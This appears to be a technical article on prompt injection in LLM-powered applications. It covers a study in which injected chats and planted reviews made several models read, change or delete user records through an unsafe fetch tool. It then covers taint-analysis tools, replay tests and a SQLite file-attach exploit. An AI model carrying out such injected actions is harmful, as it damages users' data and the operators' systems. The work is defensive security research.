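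A good score in one setting may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, withstood all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. Newer models do much better, but the difference between the two settings is a reason to be careful about untested ones.

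Some attacks seem to have kept failing while others worked reliably. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one success within 200 attempts would have been practically certain. An average therefore doesn't show a defender whether the attacks that succeed are the ones relevant to their product.

It makes sense to test coding, browsing and computer use first, because people choose agents for those tasks. A chart that an application draws without asking the user differs somewhat from all three. An agent that finds an instruction on a web page can identify it as not part of the task. When a manager types an odd request into the sales assistant, the request is the task, so the model has less basis for flagging it. These results don't show whether high browsing scores carry over to that situation.

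### Seven models and one unsafe tool

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian ran different models in the same application, their TicketOracle, which answers questions about concerts. Its assistant has one tool, which fetches any web address the model supplies and returns the response. The server has an administrative service that the tool can reach but outsiders can't. The attacker can only chat with the assistant and post text about events, such as reviews.

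In April 2026 they ran ten trials for each model in each of five scenarios. The table shows how many attacks out of ten succeeded.

| Model | Find an open port | Read user records | Change or delete records | Change records without a visible result | Act on a planted review (stricter prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
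| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single average for each model would hide much of this variation. Gemini 3 Pro Preview refused to look for open ports and GPT-oss never disclosed the user records, but both changed records every time.

The stricter prompt in the last column listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. It stopped every direct attack. With the planted review, successful attacks fell from five to none for GPT-oss and rose from six to ten for Llama. The other five models had none with either prompt. Ten trials are too few to be sure that the prompt made Llama more vulnerable, but it clearly didn't protect the model.

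The list of permitted addresses was in the prompt, so the model had to enforce it. A few lines of ordinary code in the fetching tool could have enforced the same list for all seven models. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian go further and recommend that the model supply only an event's identifier and the application build the address.

The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look. Even if the trials were independent, a model with a true failure rate of 26% would show no failures in ten trials about one time in 20. But all ten trials took place in one conversation, and Claude's refusals became shorter and firmer as the attempts went on, which suggests that earlier refusals influenced later ones. The researchers also didn't refine their prompts to defeat the models that resisted, since they were studying the application.

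The researchers' definition of success could also hide some harm. In every scenario with a visible result, an attack counted only if the assistant made the request and repeated what came back. If the assistant deleted an account and didn't mention it, the trial would count as a failed attack. In the one scenario without a visible result, the researchers checked a server log to see whether the request had arrived. Checking logs is the better method for auxiliary features, because their effects often don't appear in the reply.

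### Why a good model score does not clear the application

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack on TicketOracle, an application with an intentionally unsafe tool. A company that tested TicketOracle with either model could have concluded that it was safe. If the company later switched to a cheaper model, attackers would be able to exploit the flaw even though the application's code had not changed.

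Xu and colleagues found something similar in real software when they reviewed all the closed prompt-injection reports for OpenClaw and tried to reproduce each flaw with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only six still worked. Xu and colleagues attribute the other failures to safety training in the models; the code in the old versions of OpenClaw hadn't improved. A tester who used only these two models would have missed most of the flaws that people had already found.

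An injection score also leaves out attacks that work without fooling the model, such as the Flowise attack that replaced the model with the attacker's own server and the test string that ran on DeepSeek's website.

A company that expects a handful of attempts may accept a small chance that each one succeeds, but an attacker who can send the same email to thousands of companies needs it to work on only a few.

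A resistant model is still worth having, because some sinks can't be made safe with fixed rules. The sales assistant's email tool exists to send charts to colleagues. A rule can block addresses outside the company, but no rule can check whether the manager wanted this chart to go to this colleague, so the protection has to come from the model's judgement or from asking the manager. The company has much less excuse for relying on a model score for the chart code and the report template, because it can restrict what they do whatever the model writes.

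### Tracing output to sinks in source code

Testers can cover only the sinks they know about, and program analysis can help find the others. Tools such as CodeQL use taint analysis, which marks data from outsiders as tainted and raises a warning if it reaches a dangerous function. These tools stop tracking data at the call to the model, so researchers have built new ones that keep tracking it past the call.

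LLMSmith, from 2024, combined static analysis, which examines code without running it, with prompts that tested whether the suspected paths were real. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian report that 11 of the 20 flaws it found received CVE numbers. AgentFuzz, from 2025, uses fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs to see what goes wrong. The AgentFuzz study documented the application that passed a model's reply straight to Jinja2 as a template. Fuzzing produces evidence that a path works, but it can miss paths that its inputs don't trigger. Static analysis can find those paths, but it raises more false alarms.

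A path from an attacker to a sink has a part before the model and a part after it. TaintP2X, a tool from 2026, concentrates on the part after it, by treating the model's output as tainted and following it to the sinks. Xu and colleagues added the part before it with a method called PRISM. Their reasoning is that some text in a prompt has no effect on the output, so a tool that assumes it always does will raise needless warnings. PRISM works in three steps:

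1. It compares each piece of text inserted into a prompt with the model's output, and picks from 25 labels for how the text influenced it, such as "copied", "summarised" or "ignored". Three language models choose labels independently and discuss their differences, and PRISM keeps the labels that at least two of them support.
2. It drops the path if every label means that the text had no effect, because the model ignored it, refused, or lacked the context or ability to use it. This was the case for 7% of the 8,119 pairs in the dataset.
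3. For the remaining paths, a language model reads the source code and judges whether the output can reach a particular sink.

The team tested PRISM on 353 combinations of inserted text and sink, taken from 62 Python files. Three reviewers had judged 110 of them dangerous. The best version of PRISM found 93.6% of the dangerous combinations (recall), and 72.5% of its warnings were correct (precision). That works out to about 103 dangerous combinations found, 7 missed and 39 false alarms. The paper's error analysis lists 17 misses and 17 false alarms, which doesn't match those percentages.

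The F1 score combines the two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

PRISM's F1 was 81.7%. Flagging every combination finds all 110 but adds 243 false alarms, for an F1 of 47.5%. Language models that judged the whole path in a single step, without the labels, scored between 50.0% and 62.8%.

The labels may not account for most of the improvement. Dropping paths can reduce false alarms, but it can't help a tool find more dangerous paths, and PRISM found far more of those than the language models did on their own (their recall was between 39.1% and 68.2%). The higher recall presumably comes from giving the model a narrower question in step 3. A simpler tool that treated all output as tainted and checked only whether it reached a sink might do nearly as well, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

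Xu and colleagues also applied PRISM to the six OpenClaw flaws they could reproduce, before and after the developers fixed them. It classified all 12 versions correctly, but it judged the fixed versions safe because the model ignored the hostile text in five cases and refused in the sixth. Either response could change with a different model. A team that wants to clear an application whichever model it uses should probably treat a refusal as a sign that the attack might still work with another model.

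Two other limits matter more for the sales assistant. PRISM examines one model call at a time, but the assistant's SQL query is produced by one call and then included in the prompt for the next. The researchers think the method extends to such chains but haven't tested this. PRISM also works only if the sinks have been identified. The 22 vulnerable files in the test set had flaws in generated code, database queries, system commands, web requests and deserialisation, but none in web pages or templates, so good results on them are only weak evidence that PRISM would find a problem in the trace viewer.

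### Replaying harmful output

A team can test how an application handles harmful output without a live model by saving examples of such output and feeding them to the application directly. Ma and colleagues did this to judge whether automated repair agents had fixed the flaws in their dataset.

For each flaw, the researchers began with a published demonstration and built variants of the attack. They kept a variant only if it worked on the vulnerable version of the software and failed on the fixed one. Where an attack depended on what a model wrote, they replayed saved outputs so that the test would give the same result each time. They acknowledge that saved outputs can't include everything a model might write.

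They also collected functionality tests, which had to pass on both versions. A repair counted only if the program still built, every attack failed and every functionality test passed. Without the functionality tests, the best repair for an unsafe charting feature would be to delete the feature. PlotAI's vendor did roughly this when it disabled the vulnerable line.

Five repair agents, each paired with four models, repaired an average of 25.8% of the 41 flaws that needed a model. Rates across the 20 configurations ranged from 7% to 54%. In the same kind of software, the average repair rate for flaws that didn't need a model was 10.8 percentage points higher. The models included GPT-4o and GPT-5.2-Codex, and newer ones may well do better.

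Fifteen of the 20 configurations repaired none of the display flaws. The exact proportion means little because there were only four such flaws, and two of the agents, which work only on Python projects, could attempt just two of them. The researchers' explanation is still plausible: a repair has to remove hostile markup but keep harmless formatting, and it is easy to remove both or neither.

For every agent, failed repairs more often left an attack open in a working product (27% to 44% of each agent's failures) than stopped the attacks but broke something (11% to 25%). A company that ran only its usual functionality tests would have accepted the repairs that left an attack open. Teams that write patches by hand therefore also have reason to run replay tests, although human programmers may fail in different proportions.

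### Permission checks inside the database

The failed repair of CVE-2024-12911 shows where a check should go. This flaw in LlamaIndex let SQL from a model create files on the server. It depended on a command in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that attaches another database file to the current session and can create the file if it doesn't exist.

The repair agent added a filter that searched the query for dangerous keywords. This stopped the attack, but it also rejected harmless queries that contained a name such as "attach". Some questions might have stopped working for a company with a column for email attachments.

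LlamaIndex's developers instead used SQLite's authorizer, which lets a program permit or deny particular kinds of action. They denied attaching a database and still allowed ordinary reads. SQLite consults the authorizer after working out what the query would do, so a column named "attach" doesn't trigger the block, and an attacker can't get around it by spelling the command in an unusual way.

A keyword filter, like DeepChat's filter for diagrams, has to predict how another program will interpret some text. Enforcing the rule at the sink, in the program that interprets the text, removes the need for that prediction.

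Not every sink offers this, and `exec` still needs a sandbox. In SQLite, an authorizer rule that permits reading won't stop a query from reading another customer's orders unless someone has also restricted which tables or rows the query can see.

The case also suggests a useful pair of replay tests. A query that tries to attach a file must fail, and a query that mentions a column called "attach" must work. The keyword filter passes only the first test, while the authorizer passes both.

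### A coverage figure for the sales assistant

A team can express how much of its application such tests reach as a simple fraction:

coverage = consumers of model output with tests ÷ consumers of model output identified

A consumer should count as tested only if it has been run on at least one replayed output that would cause visible harm if the sink were unprotected, and at least one ordinary output that it must still handle correctly. Each check should look for the effect where it would occur, such as in the database, the file system or outgoing network traffic.

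Suppose the sales assistant has seven consumers of model output, and its developers have tests for only two, the database queries and the answer display. Coverage is then 2 ÷ 7, or about 29%. Even if both tests pass and the model has an excellent injection score, the developers have no direct evidence about the other five. Adding a test for the chart code would raise coverage to about 43%.

The fraction ignores severity. A suite that tested only the chart code and the report template would also get 29%, although those two might let an attacker take over the whole host program. Weighting each consumer by the harm it could do would improve the measure, but the weights would be a matter of opinion, as Vanna's severity scores were. It is probably better to publish the plain fraction with a list of the untested consumers, so readers can see that `exec` is one of them.

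Unknown sinks inflate the coverage figure. If the developers had overlooked the template, the event log and the trace viewer, they would have counted four sinks and reported 50% coverage with the same tests. A team that looked harder and found three more sinks would see its coverage fall from 29% to 20%. Coverage is therefore a poor basis for comparing products or rewarding teams unless someone has checked how each list of sinks was made. Program analysis can help check the list, as can testers who explore the product without a script.

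A single test can also miss flaws in a consumer that has several code paths. AnythingLLM handled saved messages safely but not messages that were still arriving, so a test suite that opened only the conversation history would have marked "answer display" as covered despite the flaw. If a consumer has separate code for streaming, saving and exporting, each should have its own entry in the list.

A suite that tests seven consumers one at a time can report 100% coverage without testing any of the 21 pairs they form. Some attacks in the published cases needed more than one consumer. In LangChain, hostile data could make the log reader rebuild a template, which was harmless until another part of the application rendered it. Testing all 21 pairs would be wasteful because many never exchange data. The arrows on the data-flow diagram show which pairs do.

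Evaluators of the sales assistant could sensibly start with the event log and the trace viewer. A test could replay an answer that the application's filter is supposed to block, confirm that the manager never sees it, and then open the stored copy as a developer would. In the OpenAI log-viewer case, a test suite that stopped once the filter had blocked the answer would have recorded a pass without checking the log viewer.
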